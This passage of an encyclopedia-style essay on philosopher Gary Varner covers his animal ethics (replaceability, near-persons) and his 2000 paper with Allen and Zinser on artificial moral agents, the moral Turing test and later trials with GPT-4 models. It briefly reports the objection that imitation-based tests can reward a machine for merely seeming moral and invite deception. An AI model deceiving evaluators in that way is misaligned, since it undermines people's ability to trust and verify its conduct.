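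Susana Monsó raised the most serious problem, which is that if value is only a matter of how things feel, there is no way to tell whether achieving a lifelong dream is worth more than her dog's contentment in the sun. Varner seemed to need the idea that some things are good or bad for persons regardless of how they feel, and Monsó asked why the same should not be true of animals. She argued that pigs and hens are distinct individuals, and that treating them as interchangeable wrongs them even if they never notice.

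Varner had long believed that a tumour does a man no harm if a bus kills him before he feels any effect. After he came to believe that a person's good depends on living out a chosen story, he was tempted to say that events people never knew about could harm them, even events after their deaths. He now accepted that he had to either abandon that account of persons or explain why it did not extend to animals.

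### Replacing a steer, and replacing a person

Monsó's point about individuality bears on *replaceability*, the idea that if someone painlessly kills an animal and replaces it with an equally happy one, nothing of value is lost. Suppose a pasture can support one steer. A farmer could keep the same animal there for sixteen years, or raise eight in turn, giving each two pleasant years and a painless death. Both plans give sixteen steer-years of pleasant life, and the second also provides beef. A utilitarian who wants to maximize total happiness has no reason to prefer the first.

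The argument works only for animals with good lives. Singer points out in the National Humanities Center's *Taking Life* (2011), an excerpt from his work, that the argument, even if sound, does not justify eating animals from modern factory farms. Humphreys and Attfield raised a deeper objection, that ending a good life injures the animal living it, and the second steer's pleasure does nothing for the first. An encyclopedia entry, *The Replaceability Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry*, separates two possible replies. One is that the first steer is better off with a short life than with none. The other is that, even if this doesn't make up for its death, the new animal's life restores the value lost to the world. Hare's theory supports the second reply, but that reply will persuade only people who already think value can pass from one animal to another.

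Unlike Singer, Varner accepted that the same reasoning applies to people at the critical level. If someone dies painlessly at 40, a child who would not otherwise have existed could in theory make up for the loss by enjoying as much happiness as the death prevented. But a real killing would also leave grief, unfinished plans and frightened neighbours, and nobody could be trusted to pick the exceptions. Varner therefore thought a good society's rules would treat persons as irreplaceable.

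That protects people, but for a reason many will find inadequate, since the wrong seems to lie in what the killer does to the victim. Evelyn Pluhar's *Utilitarian Killing, Replacement, and Rights* (1990) had already argued that utilitarians could not escape this objection, even by making room for rights. Singer tried to show that persons are irreplaceable. He suggested, for example, that creating a new desire is like running up a debt, which satisfying the desire only pays off. Varner rejected several of Singer's attempts, and Jeff McMahan (2025), in *Are Animals – and Persons – Morally "Replaceable"?*, also finds the debt idea untenable.

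If new happiness can make up for lost happiness, it is also good to create more happiness. Varner accepted that people have some duty to have children as long as total happiness rises, even if the average falls very low. In practice, he thought the rules should leave such decisions to individuals, and decisions about breeding animals to farmers and pet owners. Berkey replied that if a moral rule requiring everyone to have at least two children would in fact produce the most happiness, Varner would have to endorse it and could not dismiss the case as imaginary.

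### Humans who are not persons

Newborn babies and people with advanced dementia do not see their lives as stories, so they are not persons by Varner's definition. Some may have less awareness of past and future than a chimpanzee. Yet Varner wanted the rules to give all of them the same right to life as persons, because other people have close relationships with them and because people would be afraid if society placed little value on such lives.

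Humphreys and Attfield answered that many people also love animals and are deeply distressed by policies that treat them as disposable. Varner had partly accepted this. Comstock reports that Varner saw no good evidence that dogs and cats are near-persons, but thought people should treat pets as if they were. That still leaves a stray dog with less protection than an abandoned baby of similar mental capacity. The appeal to fear doesn't fully explain the difference, because although anyone might develop dementia, no adult can fear becoming an abandoned newborn. Varner's conclusion is humane, but his reasons make these people's right to life depend on how others feel about them.

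### Beef, blind hens and Singer

Varner thought people could make a reasonable case for eating small amounts of meat from cattle that graze on open land. He favoured certification schemes and bans on the worst practices, and discussed a proposal to replace cattle on some land with buffalo and slaughter the buffalo where they graze. He also defended breeding blind hens for intensive farms, where sighted hens often peck out each other's feathers. Humphreys and Attfield objected that it can be wrong to produce animals with fewer capacities than they might have had, and Monsó objected that breeding blind hens treats them as parts of a machine.

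Singer had conceded that raising merely sentient animals for food might be justifiable in theory, but he still wanted a rule against killing any animal for food, because people who eat animals come to see them as objects. Varner thought this conflicted with Singer's defence of euthanasia, in which he trusts people to allow some killings without losing respect for life in general. He also thought Singer's own reasoning relied on Hare's two levels and allowed for near-persons. Humphreys and Attfield replied that Singer's definition of a person does not require such a category.

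Norcross defended Singer on the first point. He argued that most people start with a strong presumption against killing humans, so a narrow exception is unlikely to spread. With animals, they start by assuming that killing is fine, and a rule permitting it will make them more careless about suffering. Varner said he took the worry seriously and might be "dead wrong" about people's ability to resist such carelessness. Nicolas Delon raised a related objection in 2020, arguing that Hare and Varner's theory supports alternatives to animal farming. A farmer is supposed to respect each steer as an individual while also regarding it as replaceable, and Delon doubted that anyone could keep those attitudes apart.

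By then Varner had moved some way toward his critics. At Karlsruhe, Comstock proposed a category, *far-persons*, for animals such as cows, whose conscious memories and plans stretch over minutes rather than days. Varner agreed that such animals' lives matter more than those of the merely sentient, and added that rich Western countries could afford to recognise this, for example by "moving faster toward not raising mammals (and perhaps not birds)" for slaughter. This was a considerable change from his case for beef six years earlier.

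### The missing second volume

Varner planned to work out the practical consequences in *Sustaining Animals: Envisioning Humane, Sustainable Communities*. According to Andrews, he intended to defend the use of near-persons in some medical research. He also intended to argue that wildlife managers should treat near-persons as replaceable, because giving them a right to life would have terrible results. Varner said in 2018 that the book was in progress, and his August 2019 CV lists it as under contract with Oxford.

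The sequel almost certainly never appeared. Texas A&M University credits Varner with three books, published in 1998, 2012 and 2017. Some of the material survives in shorter pieces, including a 2017 chapter on pets. Varner had said that the Karlsruhe comments would help him with the sequel, but he seems to have died without publishing an answer to Monsó.

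## How Colin Allen brought Varner to artificial moral agents

Varner's one paper on artificial intelligence began when an AI journal asked Colin Allen for an article. Allen told the story in the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, an interview published in 2010. He had also seen a list of problems on which philosophers could help, compiled by a leading AI researcher he didn't name, and one of them was how to make a machine behave ethically. Allen had taken several postgraduate courses in computer science, but he was a philosopher of science and mind, not an ethicist. So he first discussed his ideas with "an ethicist colleague", Varner, who agreed to be a co-author.

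Allen and Varner already had interests in common. Both wrote about animal minds. Allen's CV lists an anthology on function and design in biology that he co-edited in 1998, the year Varner published a book that based plants' interests on their biological functions. Allen recalled that his work on animals and his work on machines began as separate projects. He later came to think that animals might show what a machine could be like if it fell short of full moral agency.

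The journal was the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*, which was planning a special issue on philosophy, guest-edited by Varol Akman, a computer engineer at Bilkent University in Ankara. *Introduction to the special issue on philosophical foundations of artificial intelligence* (Akman, 2000) recounts that he began inviting authors in early 1999 and ended up with seven papers. His call had suggested fourteen themes, from embodied cognition to quantum physics, but not ethics. He wrote that the paper by Allen, Varner and Jason Zinser "breaks new ground".

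Zinser was probably a graduate student at the time. His faculty page, UW-Stevens Point's *Jason Zinser*, lists a master's degree in philosophy from Texas A&M and a doctorate from Florida State, but no dates. He now teaches at Stevens Point, where he earned his first degree, and works on the philosophy of biology and environmental ethics. Allen did not mention him in the interview, and there is no public account of who wrote which parts of the paper.

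### Two disagreements about being good

The title, "Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent", is a play on Immanuel Kant's *Prolegomena to Any Future Metaphysics*. An *artificial moral agent*, or AMA, is a machine designed to take moral considerations into account when it acts. Allen, Varner and Zinser began by pointing out that it is much less clear what would count as success in building a morally good machine than in building a good chess program, whose job is to win at chess. They found two separate disagreements that make this hard to settle.

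One question is what a moral agent should do. Utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham judge an act by its overall results. Kant held that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow, which rules out some acts even when they would do more good than harm. A programmer building a moral machine has to choose between such theories or find a way to do without them.

The other disagreement is about what it takes to be a moral agent. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, said that someone who saves a drowning man does the right thing whether he acts from duty or hopes to be paid. Kant thought motives mattered much more. In his example, a shopkeeper charges everyone a fair price because cheating would be bad for business, so his honesty has no moral worth. A billing program that never overcharges would meet Mill's standard for right action, but Kant would also require it to reach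 its decisions through the right sort of reasoning.

Kant's standard is also awkward to apply to machines because some philosophers see morality mainly as a struggle between duty and selfish inclination. As Allen said in the interview, that view assumes a psychology that artificial agents may not have. A machine with no selfish desires would have nothing to struggle against, and it is unclear whether it would then be an ideal moral agent or not a moral agent at all.

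### Could a machine compute the right thing to do?

Allen's first question had been whether theories like Kant's or Bentham's could be computed. The paper's answer was discouraging for both.

A robot caring for a sick woman at home might find her asleep when her next pills are due. To decide what to do, a utilitarian robot would need a description of the situation, a list of possible actions, a prediction of each action's consequences, and a way to score the results. The computer scientist James Gips set out much the same requirements in 1995. Each is hard to meet, and the predictions have no natural stopping point. Waking the woman affects her mood, which affects her daughter's visit, and so on for years. A robot with only ten options a minute would face a million possible sequences of action within six minutes, without counting other people's reactions. If it stopped looking ahead after,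 say, an hour, it might miss the most important consequence.

Kant's theory does not tell the agent to add up consequences, but it would still be hard to program. Suppose the woman is awake and refuses her pills, and the robot considers telling her they are sweets. To apply Kant's test, it must first identify the principle it would be acting on, perhaps that carers may lie to patients to get them to take medicine. It must then work out what would happen if every carer acted on that principle. Patients would presumably stop believing carers, and the lie would no longer work. To reach this conclusion, the robot would need to understand a good deal about human psychology and model the behaviour of a whole population. Allen, Varner and Zinser thought this would be much harder than forecasting the weather, although evolution might have equipped humans to do it.

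They also considered machines that would learn moral behaviour instead of following a theory. A designer might train a machine with praise and correction, as parents train a child, or let many programs compete and keep the ones that behave well. Some work on the second approach was encouraging. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by cheating the other, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. When programs play it repeatedly, cooperative ones can outperform those that cheat. But the standard game allows only two moves and its rules settle what counts as cheating, whereas the robot with the pills has to recognise without such rules that a kindly meant lie might be wrong.

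Large language models have made the training route look much more promising than it did in 2000. They gain a detailed command of moral language from human writing and further training, without anyone writing out a complete moral theory. But the decisions of trained systems are still hard to explain. In the interview, Allen said that explicit rules can at least be used to explain a decision, whereas it is often unclear why a complex system that has learned its behaviour acted as it did.

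### The moral Turing test

If philosophers can't agree on what makes an agent moral, perhaps engineers can avoid the question. In 1950, Alan Turing tried something similar with the question of whether machines can think. He proposed a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to work out which is which. Allen, Varner and Zinser considered several versions of a *moral Turing test*, which would judge a machine's moral performance by comparing it with a human's.

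In the simplest version, the judge talks to both about morality, and the machine passes if the judge can't identify it more often than by chance. Varner and his two coauthors thought this put too much weight on explaining oneself. Kant might have accepted this emphasis, but many people think young children, and even dogs, can behave well or badly without being able to give reasons. According to Akman, Robert French argued in the same special issue that a judge can expose a machine with questions that draw on a lifetime of human experience. If so, a machine could fail a conversation about morality for unrelated reasons.

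The next version is about conduct. The judge reads pairs of descriptions of things that a person and a machine have actually done, with any clues to their identity removed. Suppose two delivery vans, one driven by a person and the other by a machine, each come across an injured dog on an empty road:

- Driver A stops, calls a vet and waits, and delivers the parcels 40 minutes late.
- Driver B steers around the dog and delivers on time.

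If the judge has to say which driver is the machine, the machine can fail the test by behaving better than people do. For example, if it always stops for injured animals and people usually don't, judges will soon learn to spot it.

The *comparative* moral Turing test removes this problem by asking the judge which driver acted less morally. The judge will probably choose B, and if B is the person, that choice counts in the machine's favour. Judges compare many pairs, and the machine passes unless they pick it as less moral significantly more often than they pick the person.

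This is a lenient standard. If judges marked the machine down in 55 pairs out of 100 and the person in 45, the machine would pass, because a fair coin would give a split at least that unfavourable to the machine almost one time in five. Those 55 pairs might include one in which it drove over the dog. The authors saw that good behaviour elsewhere could hide serious wrongs in this way, and suggested a stricter rule under which the machine must not be judged worse in any pair. The test is also statistically weak because it gets easier to pass as the number of pairs falls. With only ten pairs, a machine could be judged worse in eight and still pass by the usual 5 per cent standard.

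Even the stricter rule compares the machine with people, who often behave badly. If both drivers leave the dog in the road, the machine has done no worse than the person and so satisfies the rule. The authors thought people would be much less forgiving of a machine that calculated its way to a harmful decision than of a person who made the same choice. Human-like conduct may therefore be too low a standard for machines, but the obstacles to computing the right action suggest that they can't be perfect. The authors do not say exactly what standard between the two a designer should aim for.

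### Objections, and trials with language models

Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz made the most important objection in "Against the Moral Turing Test" (2016). They argued that a test based on imitation rewards a machine for seeming moral, which leaves the test open to deception and poor reasoning. They wanted designers to build systems whose reasoning people can inspect, and to verify in advance how those systems will behave. This is a sensible demand for a robot that gives out drugs, because a hospital needs to know how it will treat future patients. A panel's approval of its past decisions is weak evidence of that if nobody knows how the robot made them. But verification requires a specification of good behaviour, and the moral Turing test was meant to work without an agreed one.

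The Norwegian-based philosopher Einar Duenger Bohn defends the test in *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), arguing that it is a good *sufficiency* test for whether an AI is acting morally. Passing is enough to show that it is, but failing does not show that it isn't. This deals with the machine that fails because judges recognise it by its good behaviour. It does less to answer Arnold and Scheutz, who worry about machines that pass. The strongest support for Bohn's position is that people also judge each other by what they say and do, without inspecting anyone's brain. Still, someone who is kind for a month to get into an old man's will would pass many behavioural tests, and few people would call him kind once they knew his motive.

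Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher known for her work on Turing, answered Bohn in "Turing's Test vs the Moral Turing Test" (2024), and he replied with *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025). Proudfoot has an unusual reading of Turing's original game, on which a machine thinks if people in the game react to it as a thinking thing. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test* contrasts her reading with two others. On one, thinking is nothing more than behaving as if one thinks. On the other, success in the game is evidence that a machine reproduces relevant features of a thinking brain.

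That idea is hard to carry over to morality. People's responses may partly determine whether something counts as intelligent, but they do not seem to determine whether an act is right, since a whole courtroom can applaud a cruel sentence. A defender of the moral test therefore can't rely on Turing's example alone and has to show that the judges' opinions are good evidence of moral conduct.

Recent experiments make this problem more pressing, because judges now rate language models' moral evaluations highly. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Eyal Aharoni and colleagues showed a representative sample of 299 US adults moral evaluations written by people and by GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, reports 286 participants, perhaps after exclusions, who all saw the same ten pairs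 of passages about social transgressions. Before they knew that a machine had written any of the passages, participants rated GPT-4's higher on almost every measure, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. When the researchers then asked which passages came from a computer, participants did significantly better than chance.

GPT-4 passed a form of the comparative test but failed the original one. The researchers suggest that people may have identified it partly because its answers seemed better, which is the possibility that had led Allen, Varner and Zinser to propose the comparative version. Another possible explanation is that people recognised its style.

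In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues ran a harder comparison, between GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, and the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The Ethicist, an advice column in the *New York Times*. About 900 Americans rated advice from both on 50 dilemmas from the column. They rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. This rules out the explanation that GPT-4 had only beaten people who were not used to writing about ethics.

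Both experiments were about words, however, and no participant read about anything a machine had done. This makes them closer to the conversation that Allen, Varner and Zinser set aside than to the test of conduct they preferred. Even very good advice from a model about the injured dog is only indirect evidence of whether it would stop the van. Based on their result, Aharoni's team warned that people who find a model's moral reasoning superior may accept harmful guidance from it without much thought.

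### Machine ethics after 2000

Allen kept working on the subject, publishing "Calculated Morality" in 2002 in a volume co-edited by Iva Smit. From 2005 he and Smit wrote a series of papers with Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale. In one of them, *Artificial morality* (2005), the three described a principal goal of the field as designing artificial agents that act *as if* they were moral agents. That wording let them pursue the engineering without settling what Mill and Kant had disagreed about.

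They also named the approaches discussed in the 2000 paper. A *top-down* approach turns a theory such as Kant's into rules, while a *bottom-up* approach lets a machine learn or evolve its behaviour. Allen came to favour a hybrid, and in the interview he gave the example of borrowing a tool. A robot should not take whatever it needs from whoever is nearby, but a rule against ever borrowing without asking would be too rigid, since someone might need the tool in an emergency. He wanted robots to learn good habits for such cases, then review the results in the light of principles and retrain the habits if they had harmed someone. He conceded that this was very hard and might be where the project became science fiction.

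The hybrid looks rather like the two-level utilitarianism that Varner later adopted from Hare, with trained habits in place of Hare's everyday rules. There is no evidence that either influenced the other. Varner began his project on Hare after the paper was published, and Allen compared his own idea to Aristotle's account of virtue.

The best-known result of this work was *Moral Machines* (Wallach and Allen 2009), a book Varner did not co-write. It described the autonomous systems of the time as "ethically blind" because their decisions involved no explicit moral reasoning, and it distinguished two ways of doing better. A drug pump with a built-in maximum dose has *operational morality*, since its designers foresaw the danger and made the decision themselves. A care robot that could notice a patient's distress and choose how to respond would have some *functional morality*. Wallach later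 called the book an early attempt to map the new field.

Some critics doubt that anyone should build such machines. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) examined the usual reasons, including preventing harm and earning public trust, and found them inadequate. They argued that companies should stop developing AMAs for sale until someone offers better reasons. They have a point about harm. A guide dog's mistake could kill its owner, and people make the dog safe by training it well and limiting its job, not by teaching it ethics. That works less well for a machine whose job has few limits. Allen replied in the interview that machines were already making choices with moral consequences, from approving card payments to allocating hospital resources, and that most could not take the resulting harms into account.

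Varner took no visible part in these debates, and his August 2019 CV lists no other publication or talk on AI. The closest entry is a set of reviews of environmental ethics websites for a newsletter on computers and philosophy in 1997. Around the time of the paper, he worked much more on cloning. He published "Should You Clone Your Dog?" in 1999 and spoke on the subject in Philadelphia, Vermont and Aberdeen between 1998 and 2001.

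The paper repeatedly mentions harm to "sentient beings" as well as to people. That phrase could have come from Allen as easily as from Varner, since Allen had been writing about animal consciousness for years. It also does not match Varner's position at the time especially well. He was still defending biocentric individualism in a talk in Colorado in March 2001, and on that view a robot that needlessly crushed flowers would also be harming something that counts morally.

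The paper is also about what machines might do to others, which is separate from whether people could owe a machine anything. In 1998 Varner had a reason to deny that a tractor has interests, but it belonged to a theory he later gave up. Under the sentientism he then adopted, whether a machine has interests would depend on whether it is conscious, and he published nothing about machine consciousness.
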